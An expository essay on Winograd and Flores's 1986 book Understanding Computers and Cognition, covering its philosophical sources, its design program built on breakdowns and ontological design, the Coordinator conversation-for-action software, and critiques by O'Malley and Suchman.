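# Winograd and Flores's program for computer design: "Using Computers: A Direction for Design"

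## The book and the ideas behind its design program

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), the American computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores criticized the assumptions behind artificial intelligence (AI) research and proposed a different basis for designing computer systems. Their proposal belongs to what is now the field of human–computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers. The proposal takes up the last of the book's three parts and depends on a few ideas from philosophy and biology that they introduce in the first.

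The preface begins, "This is a book about the design of computer technology," and Winograd and Flores spend much of the rest of it explaining why such a book needs philosophy. They write that every new technology develops within a tacit understanding of human nature and human work, and that its use then changes what people do. This is why they say that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being", the idea behind what they call ontological design. They discuss old questions such as whether computers can think in order to dissolve them, because they believe these questions arise only from a mistaken picture of thought and language. They don't claim to be writing a work of scholarship, and many of their citations are to popular accounts and the press. They think the details of academic debate matter less than what the public, including political and business decision-makers, believes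 about computers.

### The authors

Winograd came to AI through an interest in language. He studied mathematics at Colorado College and linguistics for a year in London, then joined the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he wrote the program SHRDLU between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences about a simulated tabletop of colored blocks, pyramids and boxes. The program moved the blocks, answered questions about them and explained why it had made a given move. According to *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), the program's components parsed each sentence, analyzed its meaning and made logical deductions, all using a complete internal description of the simulated tabletop.

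That completeness explains both SHRDLU's fluency and its limits. In a sample dialogue in strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017), the user asks for a block taller than the one the program is holding and wants "it" put in the box. The program prints its assumption that "it" means the taller block and continues. But its vocabulary was very small. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the magazine that SHRDLU gave an illusion of broader capabilities, and Winograd now calls the criticism "perfectly legitimate". Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 and also worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center on KRL, a language for representing knowledge in a form that programs could use. KRL went badly, partly because the computers weren't powerful enough for it. Winograd had therefore spent years building the kind of AI system he criticizes in the book.

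Flores worked in the Chilean government under President Salvador Allende between 1970 and 1973, directing state-owned corporations and serving as Minister of Economics and Minister of Finance. He also had a leading part in a large project to apply cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback, to practical management problems. The project, which historians call Project Cybersyn, was meant to help the government run Chile's nationalized industries, and the British management theorist Stafford Beer led its design. Winograd and Flores mention it only briefly in the preface, but it explains a good deal about the book's interests, because Flores had seen computing from the perspective of people trying to keep an organization working.

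After the coup of 1973, Flores spent three years in prison, where he read philosophy that friends and family smuggled in. The Chilean government would release him only if he had a job waiting abroad, and two Stanford professors, Bob Floyd and George Dantzig, found grant money for a research post in computer science. Winograd told Vendelø that he had never heard of Flores, his new colleague, until a Chilean scientist, Francisco Varela, asked about him at a meeting. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and their conversations about it grew into a paper, then a monograph and eventually a book. They also went to informal lunches at Berkeley led by the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus had been attacking AI research, including SHRDLU, for years.

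### How the book is arranged

Winograd and Flores divide their twelve chapters into three parts. Part I, "Theoretical Background", opens with an introduction, followed by chapters on the rationalistic tradition, on understanding and being, on the biology of cognition, and on language and commitment. The sixth chapter draws them together. Part II, "Computation, Thought, and Language", applies the result to computers in chapters 7 to 10, which cover representation, machine intelligence, language understanding and the AI research of the early 1980s (the text is dated December 21, 1984).

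Part III, "Design", is short for a book with "design" in its subtitle. It has only two of the book's twelve chapters. Chapter 11, "Management and conversation", covers office work and the manager's job, and chapter 12, "Using computers: A direction for design", discusses what to build. Winograd has since spoken of "a kind of open promissory note at the end", meaning that the theory ought to guide the design of systems but he had yet to show how.

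### The rationalistic tradition

Winograd and Flores use "rationalistic tradition" to mean the view that there is an objective world of things with definite properties, that the mind represents them with explicit symbols, and that thinking consists of manipulating those symbols by rules. On this view, language serves mainly to pass the resulting descriptions from one person to another.

In an essay reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus trace this view from Descartes, who assumed that all understanding consists in forming and manipulating representations. They follow it through Hobbes, for whom reason was "nothing but reckoning", to Leibniz, who hoped for an alphabet of human thoughts. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned the view into a research program. According to their physical symbol system hypothesis, a system that manipulates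 symbols by formal rules has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. If this is right, a large enough digital computer with a suitable program can be intelligent in the same sense as a person.

Choosing how to get to work illustrates the account of decisions as choices among given options. A commuter lists the options (bus, train, car), works out the time and cost of each, and takes the best. Winograd and Flores would accept that people sometimes do this, but they object that the account starts after the options have been listed. On an ordinary day nobody lists "move to another city", though it would shorten the trip, but somebody might after a quarrel with the boss. In a passage on managers, Winograd and Flores say that the hard part is understanding how the relevant alternatives "come into being", which a theory of choosing among given options does not explain.

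### Readiness-to-hand and breakdown

Winograd and Flores turned for an alternative to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, particularly his account of everyday tools in *Being and Time* (1927). Someone driving a nail normally thinks about the nail, or the shelf they are putting up, and does not notice the hammer. Heidegger called this way of being available for use readiness-to-hand. In Winograd and Flores's interpretation, the carpenter needs no explicit representation of the hammer, and the ability to act comes from "familiarity with hammering".

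When the hammer's head works loose, the carpenter stops and looks, and the hammer becomes an object with properties: a wooden handle, a steel head, and a bad fit between them. Heidegger calls this condition presence-at-hand. Winograd and Flores call the interruption a breakdown, and they use the word for any break in smooth activity that makes a tool, a practice or an assumption noticeable. A student's post on the class blog Interaction Culture, *We design ourselves in language!* (2007), gives an example from typing. The keyboard did not exist for the writer until they accidentally pressed the caps key and the words came "screaming" back.

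Winograd and Flores conclude from this, following their reading of Heidegger, that objects and properties arise in breakdowns and are not simply there in the world to be described. Capurro (1992), in *Informatics and Hermeneutics*, thinks this simplifies Heidegger and misses his point. Heidegger described three kinds of disturbance: a tool may be damaged or unsuitable, missing when someone needs it, or sound but in the way. The tool does not become a bare thing in any of these cases, because the carpenter still meets the broken hammer as something for hammering. On Capurro's reading, the disturbance reveals the whole web of purposes in which the tool had its place. He also denies that Heidegger opposed scientific rationality, though a reader of Winograd and Flores might easily get the impression that he did.

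The complaint looks fair as a point of scholarship. It matters less for a theory of design, which doesn't need to settle what Heidegger thought about being in order to use the distinction between a tool that works unnoticed and one the user is forced to notice. Winograd acknowledged that the borrowing was selective. In a 1989 talk, printed in *Heidegger et la conception des systèmes informatiques* (Winograd 1993), he said that computer scientists knew Heidegger almost exclusively through Dreyfus's interpretations, and had taken up the notions closest to daily life and left the more radical questions alone.

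Winograd and Flores also reached this conclusion through the work of the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving spots. When an observer says that the frog's eye recognizes flies, "fly" is the observer's word, and nothing in the frog need correspond to it. Maturana held that an organism comes to fit its surroundings through a history of interactions that change its structure, which he called structural coupling, and that this fit does not require an internal model of them. The design program takes from him the idea that a system can suit the setting in which people use it without containing a full model of that setting, provided that people can keep changing the system.

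### Background

The unnoticed hammer is one example of how people act and speak against a background of shared practices and assumptions that gives their words and actions meaning. Suppose a thirsty guest asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. A host who says yes, thinking of the moisture inside the vegetables, has given a true but useless answer. Nobody states in advance that "water" here means water to drink. Someone worried about damp near the wiring could ask the same question and need a different answer, and no list of such cases is ever complete.

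Winograd and Flores write, "Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit." They draw on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation and a student of Heidegger's, who argued that people cannot understand anything without prejudice, in the literal sense of judgment in advance. A person can examine one assumption at a time, but only while relying on other assumptions.

The psychologist Claire O'Malley, reviewing the book in *Book Reviews* (1988), could not tell whether Winograd and Flores meant that complete articulation is logically impossible or only that it is hopeless in practice. The weaker reading is probably enough for design, since programmers face the practical problem either way. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and favored formal logic, complained in a note titled *Winograd's vagueness* (1986) that the book barely presented its attack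 on the rationalistic view. But he liked the refrigerator question and granted that some of the book's examples posed problems for the formal methods AI had used so far. He proposed better formal methods, perhaps including a formal treatment of context.

### Speech acts and commitment

The remaining idea comes from the philosophy of language. In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often do something by speaking, as when they promise, apologize or name a ship. These are speech acts. Searle developed the theory and sorted such acts into five types, all of which can turn up in one household's dealings with a plumber:

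| Type | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Vouches for the truth of something | "The kitchen tap is leaking." |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Could you look at it tomorrow?" |
| Commissive | Takes on a future action | "I'll be there at nine." |
| Expressive | Expresses a feeling or attitude | "Sorry about the mess." |
| Declaration | Makes something so by saying it | "You're hired." |

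Winograd and Flores were most interested in what a speaker becomes answerable for. A plumber who says "I'll be there at nine" and turns up at noon has broken a promise, not just made a bad forecast, and the customer is entitled to complain. This is what Winograd and Flores mean by commitment. It extends to plain statements, because a person who says that the tap is leaking can expect to answer for it if the tap is dry.

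Winograd and Flores thought that speech act theorists had not gone far enough, because they tried to state the conditions for each act independently of context. Whether "tomorrow" includes the evening, or whether "look at it" includes fixing it, depends on a background that speaker and listener share, and it takes both of them to make a promise. Misunderstandings will therefore happen, but in Winograd and Flores's view language works without an objective standard of meaning, so long as breakdowns are infrequent and both parties are ready to talk when one occurs. O'Malley objected that language must at some point refer to the world, and that one can say so without holding the naive theory of reference that Winograd and Flores attribute to AI. Her objection applies to their theory of meaning, but not to the observation that requests and promises create obligations. Flores's company later built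 that observation into a message program called the Coordinator.

### The conclusion that Part III starts from

By the end of Part II, Winograd and Flores have applied these ideas to the computer. A program operates on representations that its designers chose in advance. It has a background only to the extent that someone has articulated one and written it into the code, and the argument about background implies that this work never ends. In a situation the designers did not foresee, a person can ask questions or draw on a lifetime of unstated familiarity, but the program has only the distinctions its designers gave it. Winograd and Flores also hold that a program cannot promise anything, because the people who build and use it are responsible for what it does. They conclude that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior." In Part III they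 therefore stop asking how to make a computer think or understand, and ask what people, who already share a background and make commitments to one another, can do with computers.

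## Design as anticipating breakdowns and changing what people do

In chapter 12, Winograd and Flores treat a business as a network of recurrent conversations. Customers place orders, clerks ask suppliers for goods, and managers ask for figures. Much the same exchanges happen every week with different names and amounts, and they tend to go wrong in the same ways. A designer who learns how they go wrong can build a tool that prevents the failures or helps people recover from them. The tool will also change the conversations and fail in new ways, so the designer has to think about those failures too.

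### Looking for the failures

Winograd and Flores both helped write *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988), which presents a short version of the method as a job description. The designer identifies recurring breakdowns and prepares interventions that let people settle into a new way of working. A breakdown can be as small as a pen running out of ink, and it can be welcome, as when a friend knocks at the door while someone is writing.

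Suppose salespeople at a furniture shop send delivery requests to the warehouse, and customers keep ringing to ask where their sofas are. A designer who blames slow information might speed up the requests. Another might ask what happens after a request arrives, and find that nobody at the warehouse says yes or no, so the salespeople take silence for a promise. A list of unanswered requests would fix that, but it would also give the warehouse staff a reason to accept everything at once just to clear the list, making promises they hadn't thought about.

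Flores and colleagues use electronic mail to show how a tool can bring new breakdowns. E-mail let people communicate across the old structures of their organizations, but then they received more messages than they could handle. Even researchers who designed computer systems kept apologizing for being two weeks behind with their messages. Editors, librarians and secretaries filtered what came through older media, but few organizations had yet developed such roles for e-mail. A designer who saw a network only as a way of connecting people to information would have had no reason to expect this overload.

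Designers therefore notice different things depending on what they think the work consists of. Flores and colleagues argue that the builders of management information systems thought it consisted of data, and so gave managers more data, faster. Flores and colleagues judge that these systems largely failed, because managers need information only when it bears on something they have to do. Builders of decision support and expert systems thought the work consisted of choosing among alternatives, which assumes that somebody has already identified the alternatives. People who design around messages are also limited, because "they cannot escape designing something to do with messages." Flores and colleagues start from what people do by speaking and writing to one another, such as requesting and promising.

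Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, illustrates the difference with a nurse who phones the hospital pharmacy, finds out which drugs it has and orders one. A designer concerned with information would study the drug database and the rules for choosing a drug. A designer using Winograd's language/action perspective, which starts from what people do with language, would study the order itself, including the talk about availability before it and the exchanges after it until someone has filled it. Winograd accepts that the database matters and has to be designed, but he thinks a designer's perspective determines which questions they ask first, and that the finished system will look different as a result.

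### Systematic domains and what freezes in them

Some conversations recur so often that people stop working out the terms each time. If nurses keep asking a doctor whether to give a child a drug now or with the morning medicines, somebody will eventually add a box for the time to the form. Winograd and Flores call an area of work a systematic domain once people have made its recurrent distinctions explicit enough for rules to handle. When a doctor orders a drug, a program that doesn't understand medicine can then fill in the date and the standard dose, and offer the generic name for a brand name.

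Business programs of this kind were already common, from airline counters to grocery stores, and Winograd calls them "frozen conversation structures". The programmers have taken their understanding of one specialized conversation and fixed it in code. The program works until that conversation changes. Staff then start working around it, and Winograd names this as a frequent reason computer systems fail.

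His example is a hospital program that records each patient's diet as one choice from a list, such as no salt or diabetic. The hospital then begins to limit some patients' cholesterol. Adding "low cholesterol" to the list isn't enough, because a patient on any of the existing diets may need it too. The staff could add combinations such as "no salt, low cholesterol" and "diabetic, low cholesterol", but that doubles the list, and each further yes-or-no requirement, such as high potassium, doubles it again. With *n* original diets and *k* such requirements, the list needs *n* × 2<sup>*k*</sup> entries, so ten diets and three requirements need 80 entries. A program that treated diet as separate dimensions would need only the original list and three boxes to tick.

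Winograd says that the original designer could not have anticipated this, which is awkward for a method that depends on anticipating breakdowns. It follows that designers should let people change the distinctions later. Winograd and Flores had drawn the same lesson from Maturana, and in a passage that O'Malley quotes in *Book Reviews* they favor designs that "allow for modification and evolution". Winograd's simplest suggestion, following the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, is a "Notes" field in which staff can write ordinary sentences. A nurse could type "low cholesterol" there on the first day a doctor asked for it. But the kitchen couldn't automatically count low-cholesterol meals from notes that each nurse words differently, so the hospital would still want a dedicated field before long.

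According to *Better Mythology*, organizations often fix a workflow in software before they have any experience of using it, so it is wrong from the start and matches the work even less as the business changes.

### A hospital ward in Norway

Winograd's longest example is a ward for children with respiratory problems, which Jens Kaasbøll and other researchers had studied in a Norwegian hospital. Winograd uses Kaasbøll's description to show what a designer should ask before designing or introducing a computer system. Nobody introduced a system on the ward or designed one in detail.

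On the day shift, one nurse, called the treating nurse, gave out medicines between 8:00 and 9:30. Children came to her from the doctor with scraps of paper listing the day's dose and any changes. The ward also had prescription forms, medicine cards, a list on the treatment-room wall of medicines needed at other hours, a "curve sheet" for recording what each child had received, and the Kardex, a file of diagnoses and care plans. When she had finished, the treating nurse took her papers to the ward office and went through them with each of the other nurses in turn. For each child, the other nurse read out which medicines were due, and the treating nurse said what she had given.

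On one fairly quiet day this review lasted from 9:30 until 13:25. The researchers counted at most 30 minutes of it as effective paperwork. The rest was delay, because someone else was using the papers or one of the nurses was dealing with an interruption. An analyst looking for waste would propose putting the records in a shared database, so that nobody would have to wait for a sheet of paper and the program could do the copying and comparing.

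But updating and comparing took only a small part of the 30 minutes. The nurses spent most of it on short conversations about things they came across in the papers. They told each other how the children were doing and decided which record to believe when two disagreed. They changed some medicines after a little negotiation, tried to find out why the pharmacy hadn't sent a drug, and reminded the treating nurse about a test she had forgotten. A program that reconciled the records by itself would take away the occasion for these conversations.

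Winograd says that a designer who has noticed these conversations can make another place for them, possibly a better one, so he isn't defending the paper. The nurses lost nearly three and a half hours to waiting and interruptions, and the old routine was hardly worth preserving as it stood. The evidence is thin, because the timings come from a single day on a single ward. Nobody automated the review, so the loss that Winograd warns of is a prediction, though a plausible one, because several of the listed conversations affected a child's treatment.

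The ward's records would have misled a designer in other ways. The researchers noticed that some medicines were missing from the cards, and the treating nurse told them everybody knew the child would be having those medicines anyway. Someone had erased them only because the child had been in intensive care for a few days. Nurses also had reason to keep their mistakes out of the Kardex, since patients could sue them and the hospital could punish them. The Kardex mattered to nurses professionally as their counterpart to the physicians' medical records, so a proposal to merge it into a common file might have met resistance that had little to do with medication.

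Winograd would have designers ask similar questions about a pharmacy that fills prescriptions automatically, such as who decides what the order form can express and whom a doctor can talk to when an order doesn't fit the form. He says conventional designers answer these questions too, but often by default and after things have gone wrong. He also admits that studying conversations won't tell a designer where to put the terminals. A system might work well if nurses walked back to the nursing station before giving each dose, but fail because they don't.

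### Designing ways of being

If the review disappeared, the job of nursing on that ward would change. Going over every child with a colleague in the morning was part of a nurse's work there and helped her know her patients. Winograd and Flores mean this kind of change when they speak of designing ways of being. Ontology is the study of what exists and what it is to exist. They call design ontological because they think tools affect both what people find to deal with in their world and what kind of worker, customer or manager a person can be.

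Flores and colleagues give a plainer account, in which an ontology is a set of distinctions for observing, taking part and designing. People who use a system take on the distinctions that its designers built into it. Winograd gives the example of a library that set up an indexing system for a collection of documents and then extended it to the whole library. People there came to call everything in the index a document, including the books and magazines. This may be little more than a change in vocabulary, but it shows how a designer can unintentionally alter the way people divide up their work.

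Later writers applied the idea well beyond offices. In *Ontological Designing*, the design theorist Anne-Marie Willis (2006) describes a "double movement" in which people design their world and the world they have made "acts back on us and designs us". She borrows the example of an experienced lathe operator, who judges the work by the color of the waste metal, the smell of the cutting oil and the sound of the cut, and who acquires these skills by working with that machine. On Willis's account, whoever designed the lathe also helped design the operator. She extends the claim to administrative systems and their forms, filing cabinets and workstations.

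Willis recognizes that the idea, if broadened too far, could become the commonplace that people's surroundings influence them, with no account of what counts as surroundings or how the influence works. She answers that the relation is circular. People interpret things as they use them, and what they learn affects what they make next, whereas in environmental determinism the influence runs only one way.

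The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who got to know Flores in Berkeley in the early 1980s, also took up the idea. In the Northwestern Center for HCI + Design's *Dialogue on Pluriversal Design* (2020), he called the line about ways of being the most succinct definition of ontological design he knew. He had read the book when it came out but said he grasped the scope of the idea only about ten years before the discussion. For Escobar, "tools" includes institutions and services, and he applies the idea to people defending their land against ecological devastation, who he thinks are also defending a way of life. His book *Designs for the Pluriverse* grew out of this thinking.

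### Whether any of this guides a designer

Knowing that tools shape the people who use them doesn't tell a designer what to do differently. The double movement is true of every design, including bad hospital records as well as good ones, so it can't help a designer choose between them. Willis wants her theory to guide practice, and she argues for particular ways of designing in a time of ecological unsustainability, but her recommendations seem to come from her concern for sustainability rather than from the theory. A designer who didn't share that concern could accept everything she says about lathes and carry on as before. Escobar's use of the idea depends on his political commitments in the same way.

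The advice about breakdowns gives a designer more to work with. On the ward, it leads to questions a designer could ask before writing any code: what the nurses do while they compare the papers, who will be able to change the list of diets, and whom a doctor can ask when an order doesn't fit. A designer who took the answers seriously would build a different system. But they still wouldn't know how much waiting the nurses should accept for the sake of those conversations, and chapter 12 contains no method for working that out.

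O'Malley was disappointed with the book on this point. She found the ideas stimulating but thought that Winograd and Flores "promised much but didn't deliver", and concluded that they provide ways of thinking about design but no theory for it. One of her own examples supports her. In the Alternate Reality Kit, an experimental interface of the time, users handled simulated objects much as they would real ones, but they could also change the strength of gravity with a slider. Nothing in the physical world corresponds to the slider, so reaching for it may break the feeling of handling things directly. The idea of breakdown helps a designer see that this is a problem and that the shift should be as smooth as possible, but not how to make it smooth or which controls will cause trouble.

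The best reply comes from Flores and colleagues, who say they never meant "theory" as something that makes predictions, the way a mathematical theory in physics does. They mean a set of distinctions, which people should judge by the results of designing with it. As a precedent, they cite data storage, where a jumble of practices gradually gave way to a small, coherent theory and general tools such as relational databases.

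This answers the complaint that the book has no predictive theory. The comparison with databases helps Flores and his colleagues less, because relational theory gives designers exact operations with provable results, and "look for recurring breakdowns" doesn't. The reply also commits them to a practical test. That test doesn't apply to the analysis of the Norwegian ward, since nobody built anything there. The system they put forward for judgment in 1988 was the Coordinator, which companies were already using for sales, finance and general management.

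## Conversations for action and the Coordinator

Chapter 11 of *Understanding Computers and Cognition* treats management as making commitments and keeping track of them. A sales manager who promises a customer 200 chairs by the end of May relies on a promise from the factory, which relies on one from a timber supplier. The manager spends much of the day checking whether those promises still hold. Flores and colleagues later described management as "the creation and development of conversations for completing action."

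Winograd and Flores thought that most people, including most managers, don't recognize poor coordination as a problem even when they face its consequences every day. People complain, for example, that invoices take too long to reach the branch offices, but they don't look at how they and their colleagues make and answer requests. In a passage of chapter 11 that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman quotes in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Winograd and Flores write that people are "more or less blind" to the part commitment plays in their work. The Coordinator grew out of Flores's training, which taught people to notice that part by distinguishing the kinds of commitment they made and saying when each one was due.

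### The moves in a conversation

The program's central idea is the conversation for action, a sequence of speech acts that starts with a request or an offer and ends when neither party is waiting for the other to act. A request has conditions of satisfaction, meaning what must be the case for the requester to accept it as fulfilled. Winograd draws the conversation as a network of states. Each speech act moves the conversation from one state to another, and each state leaves the two people only a few kinds of move. For a conversation that starts with a request, the main ones are these:

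| Where the conversation stands | Requester's moves | Other person's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Request made, no answer yet | Cancel the request | Promise, decline or counter-offer |
| Counter-offer made | Accept it, counter-offer again or cancel the request | Wait for an answer |
| Promise made | Cancel the request | Report completion or cancel the promise |
| Completion reported | Declare satisfaction or reject the report | Wait for an answer |

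Either person can also back out or propose new conditions at any stage.

Flores and colleagues mention a financial report that somebody needs for a meeting on Thursday. Suppose that on Monday Ruth, who is running the meeting, asks Tom for the report by Wednesday evening. She wants his answer by noon on Tuesday so that she can find the figures elsewhere if he says no. Tom makes a counter-offer, saying he can finish by Wednesday if he leaves out the Denver office. Ruth accepts, and Tom has promised a report without Denver.

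On Wednesday afternoon he sends it and reports completion. Ruth finds no comparison with last year. She hadn't asked for one, because every earlier report had included it, but Tom is new and didn't know. She rejects his report of completion, and the conversation returns to the state it was in after his promise, in which he still has to do what she requested. He adds the comparison and reports completion again, and Ruth declares that she is satisfied. If she had called off the meeting on Tuesday, she could have canceled the request, and if Tom had fallen ill, he could have canceled his promise. Either would have completed the conversation, but Ruth would have had no report.

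Winograd expects disagreements like the one over last year's figures. He says that conditions of satisfaction depend on how each party understands the request and are not "objective realities", so Ruth and Tom can disagree about the conditions in good faith. The network adds a definite point at which the disagreement becomes apparent.

People often make these moves without words. A nod can be a promise, and a requester who says nothing for long enough may count as satisfied. A manager doesn't ask employees to come to work every morning, because "You're hired" already included that request, but if someone stays home she can complain as though she had asked. Winograd doesn't offer the network as a model of what either person is thinking or as a rule about what they ought to do. The network also leaves out the work itself (Tom adding up the figures) and any argument about the conversation, such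 as "You can't order me to do that!"

### How the Coordinator used them

Action Technologies built the Coordinator for IBM-compatible personal computers and combined the network with electronic mail, a word processor and a calendar. To start a new message, Ruth had to choose a request, an offer or a "conversation for possibilities", an open discussion that might lead to requests later. If she chose a request, the program prompted her for Tom's name, the names of anyone who should get a copy, a keyword for grouping related conversations and a short heading. It then displayed the question "What is your request?", and she could type whatever she liked.

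The program then prompted the user for three optional dates: one for Tom's answer, one for completion and one for an alert. Winograd reports that experienced users almost always gave at least one, and that the dates did a surprising amount to make conversations effective.

When Tom selected "Answer", the program determined the state of the conversation from the earlier moves and listed only the moves that made sense for him. He could promise, counter-offer, decline, or report completion if he had already done the job. Once he had promised, "Decline" disappeared from his menu. If he couldn't deliver, he had to cancel the promise, and he could make a new one at the same time. He could also acknowledge the request, send an interim report, undertake to answer by a certain day, or write a "free-form" message, all without changing the state of the conversation. The program supplied stock wording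 for the formal moves, such as "I promise to do as you request", and users sent a surprising number of messages without adding to it.

The Coordinator filed every message under a conversation, so Tom could list the conversations in which somebody was waiting for him, or the ones in which he had promised something. These lists could differ. If Ruth offered to lend him an assistant, she would be waiting for his reply, although he had promised her nothing. He could also list everything due on a given date, and the program hid completed conversations unless he asked for them. Flores and colleagues say they organized the system around the question "What do I have to do now?"

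The program did all this without interpreting anything Ruth wrote. Winograd's rule is to "let people do the interpretation of natural language" and have the program handle only the structure that people declare. His example is the one-word request "Noon?", which is clear to two colleagues who often have lunch together. The program needs to be told only that it is a request, who sent it and who should answer. This rule follows from the book's argument about background, and it suited the computers of the 1980s, which were far less able than today's language models to work with ordinary prose.

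The Coordinator's weakness is that its records depend on users labeling their messages accurately. If Ruth sends "I need the figures by Wednesday" as a free-form message, Tom's list of promises will never include it. If Tom says he has finished a report he hasn't started, the program will accept this until Ruth objects.

### How it fared in organizations

Winograd wrote in 1987 that the Coordinator improved "work capacity and effectiveness in a variety of settings", and in chapter 11 he and Flores mention people running large software projects who said it had greatly improved their productivity. Both claims come from the program's designers, and Flores's company was selling it. They give no measurements and no comparison with offices that used ordinary e-mail. The improvement could have come from the network of moves, from putting dates on requests, or just from having e-mail.

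Suchman cites outside evidence from a field experiment that Johnson and colleagues published in 1986 and a 1990 conference paper by Bullen and Bennett, *Learning from user experience with groupware*, on software for people who work in groups. She takes both to show that people used some features of the Coordinator and ignored others as it suited them. She says one could call this a failure of the design or of the users, but it might also explain the program's success, which would then owe more to its adaptability than to its theory. If so, sales of the Coordinator are a poor test of the theory, because a company whose staff sent everything as free-form messages might still have been happy with the program.

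The designers are more informative about what went wrong. New users who took the program for an e-mail system complained of regimentation, and some critics called it "missionary software", meaning that outsiders with a dogma were imposing it on the office. The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction* (Dix, Finlay and colleagues, 1993) described it as structured e-mail whose users must fit into the conversation for action. Flores and colleagues pointed out that anyone could send a free-form message, but they admitted that this was "not the whole story". Once a program has a label for requests, the recipient of an unlabeled message may conclude that the sender isn't asking for anything. It becomes hard to make a tentative suggestion and see whether anybody takes it up.

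The labels could also sound rude. A person may get a visitor to leave without offense by looking at their watch and stacking the papers on their desk, but saying "I request that you leave" would offend. The programmers who adapted the Coordinator for Italy learned to avoid the Italian word for "request", because "Only the government requests. Other people 'invite.'" Flores and colleagues expected the labels to sound less stiff as a group got used to them. They also wanted people to keep having vaguer conversations in person, around the coffeepot or in the corridor.

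Some of that talk is essential to getting work done. Winograd cites Schneider and Howard's study of a factory that was introducing a production planning system. Schedulers there spent nearly half their time in meetings, competing with colleagues over shop capacity and whose job should go first. One of them compared it to "butting heads", and an expediter said that getting a part out was "a matter of trust built up over time". Schneider and Howard warned against redesigning the work to eliminate these dealings. A program could have recorded the requests and promises in them, but the record wouldn't have given the expediter the working relationships he relied on.

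The Coordinator's designers reported that it did best where people already knew what others expected of them and felt secure in their jobs. Winograd's *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994) gives similar evidence. It reports that the Coordinator and its successors had much more success in managing engineering change orders at a large manufacturing division than in structuring the dealings of researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. As a rule of thumb, Winograd wrote, people welcome explicit structure where they already work with paper forms and rigid data-processing programs, but resent it where they have been getting by with e-mail. The conversation for action is therefore a good basis for handling routine procedures. This is a narrower claim than that of Flores and colleagues, who in 1988 called its distinctions universal and proposed them as a foundation for supporting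 office work in general.

### A tool that draws attention to itself

O'Malley pointed out a conflict between the program and the book's philosophy. Winograd and Flores admire the hammer because a carpenter can use it without noticing it. People normally make requests and promises with similarly little thought, but the Coordinator forces them to decide what kind of speech act they are performing before they can, for example, ask for a report.

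Flores and colleagues intended this. They say that having to label a message "coaches" users by leading them to ask what they are trying to do. In time, they say, people acquire a "new common sense" about requests and promises and carry it into conversations away from the computer. A defender could add that learners always notice their tools, as a new driver thinks about the clutch at every gear change but stops after a few months.

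This is a reasonable defense of the first few months of use, but it is less convincing for someone who has used the program for years, because Flores and colleagues wanted the questions to keep making users think. They hoped that having to decide whether to declare a conversation complete would make a user consider what was still missing and who was responsible for it. A user who picks "Request" from habit finds the tool unobtrusive but no longer gets the coaching. The same paper says that good design lets work "flow smoothly", but it doesn't explain how much interruption the coaching is worth.

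### Who chooses the categories

Suchman, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, made the more serious charge that the Coordinator carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over its users. Her criticism began with the theory of speech acts. Researchers who analyze recordings of real conversation have found that listeners help shape what a speaker turns out to mean by how they respond while the speaker is still talking. If so, an utterance doesn't come with a fixed intention that anyone can label. The Coordinator avoids this difficulty by making users label their own intentions, and keeps a record that others can later use to hold them to account.

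She then discussed the politics of categories, drawing on the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of teenagers who classified cars and their drivers in elaborate detail. Adults had put them in the category "teenagers", and by calling themselves "hotrodders" they gained a category that they controlled, including who belonged to it. Suchman thought that the Coordinator did the opposite. Office workers already had their own ways of describing what they did for one another, and designers and managers were replacing these with a standard set. She compared this to the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of how soldiers were drilled in the 18th century.

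Suchman also saw something of a contradiction in the designers' claims. They offered a cure for a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but said it worked best where authority was already stable. She concluded that the program was a tool for reproducing "an established social order". She overstates the contradiction, since a newspaper office can be frantic at deadline even though everyone in it knows who the editor is. But her conclusion doesn't depend on the contradiction, and Flores and colleagues nearly concede that conclusion when they say they are designing mainly for offices where people aren't renegotiating authority.

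Winograd replied with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, putting in money from customers and taking out money for suppliers. This worked well enough with an employee or two. As the business grew, he needed to know what each sum was for, and so did the tax authorities. If every firm invented its own bookkeeping, firms couldn't match their accounts against each other's. Winograd thinks that explicit requests and promises do for coordination what standard bookkeeping does for accounts in a company with 10,000 employees, most of whom will never meet. He thinks a large organization needs standard procedures, so the question is how to impose them appropriately.

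Winograd also thought Suchman had mistaken the purpose of the theory. He and Flores had never claimed that it captured everything in a conversation, any more than a notation for dance captures everything in a dance. But he took from her paper that explicit commitments suit some situations better than others, that designers can represent people's work successfully only if those people take part, and that it is dangerous to believe that any representation captures what matters to them.

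In her rejoinder, *Speech Acts and Voices* (Suchman 1995), Suchman denied objecting to categories as such. She wanted to know who defines them and who has to live under them. The Coordinator's categories seemed to her to express a manager's view of what goes wrong in an office, a view its designers presented as universal. She did not fault managers for holding this view, but argued that presenting it as everyone's makes other people's concerns hard to see. She also held that Winograd could not settle the matter by showing that the program made coordination more effective, because people in an organization disagree about what counts as effective. She acknowledged that she had based her critique on the designers' writings and had not studied anyone using the program.

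Given that last point, she offers good reason to ask whose interests a set of categories serves, but no evidence that the Coordinator made any worker's life worse. Winograd shows that shared categories can let strangers work together, and that standardization isn't oppressive in itself. But his comparison with bookkeeping doesn't answer her question, because particular people write accounting rules too, and the people those rules affect may want different ones.

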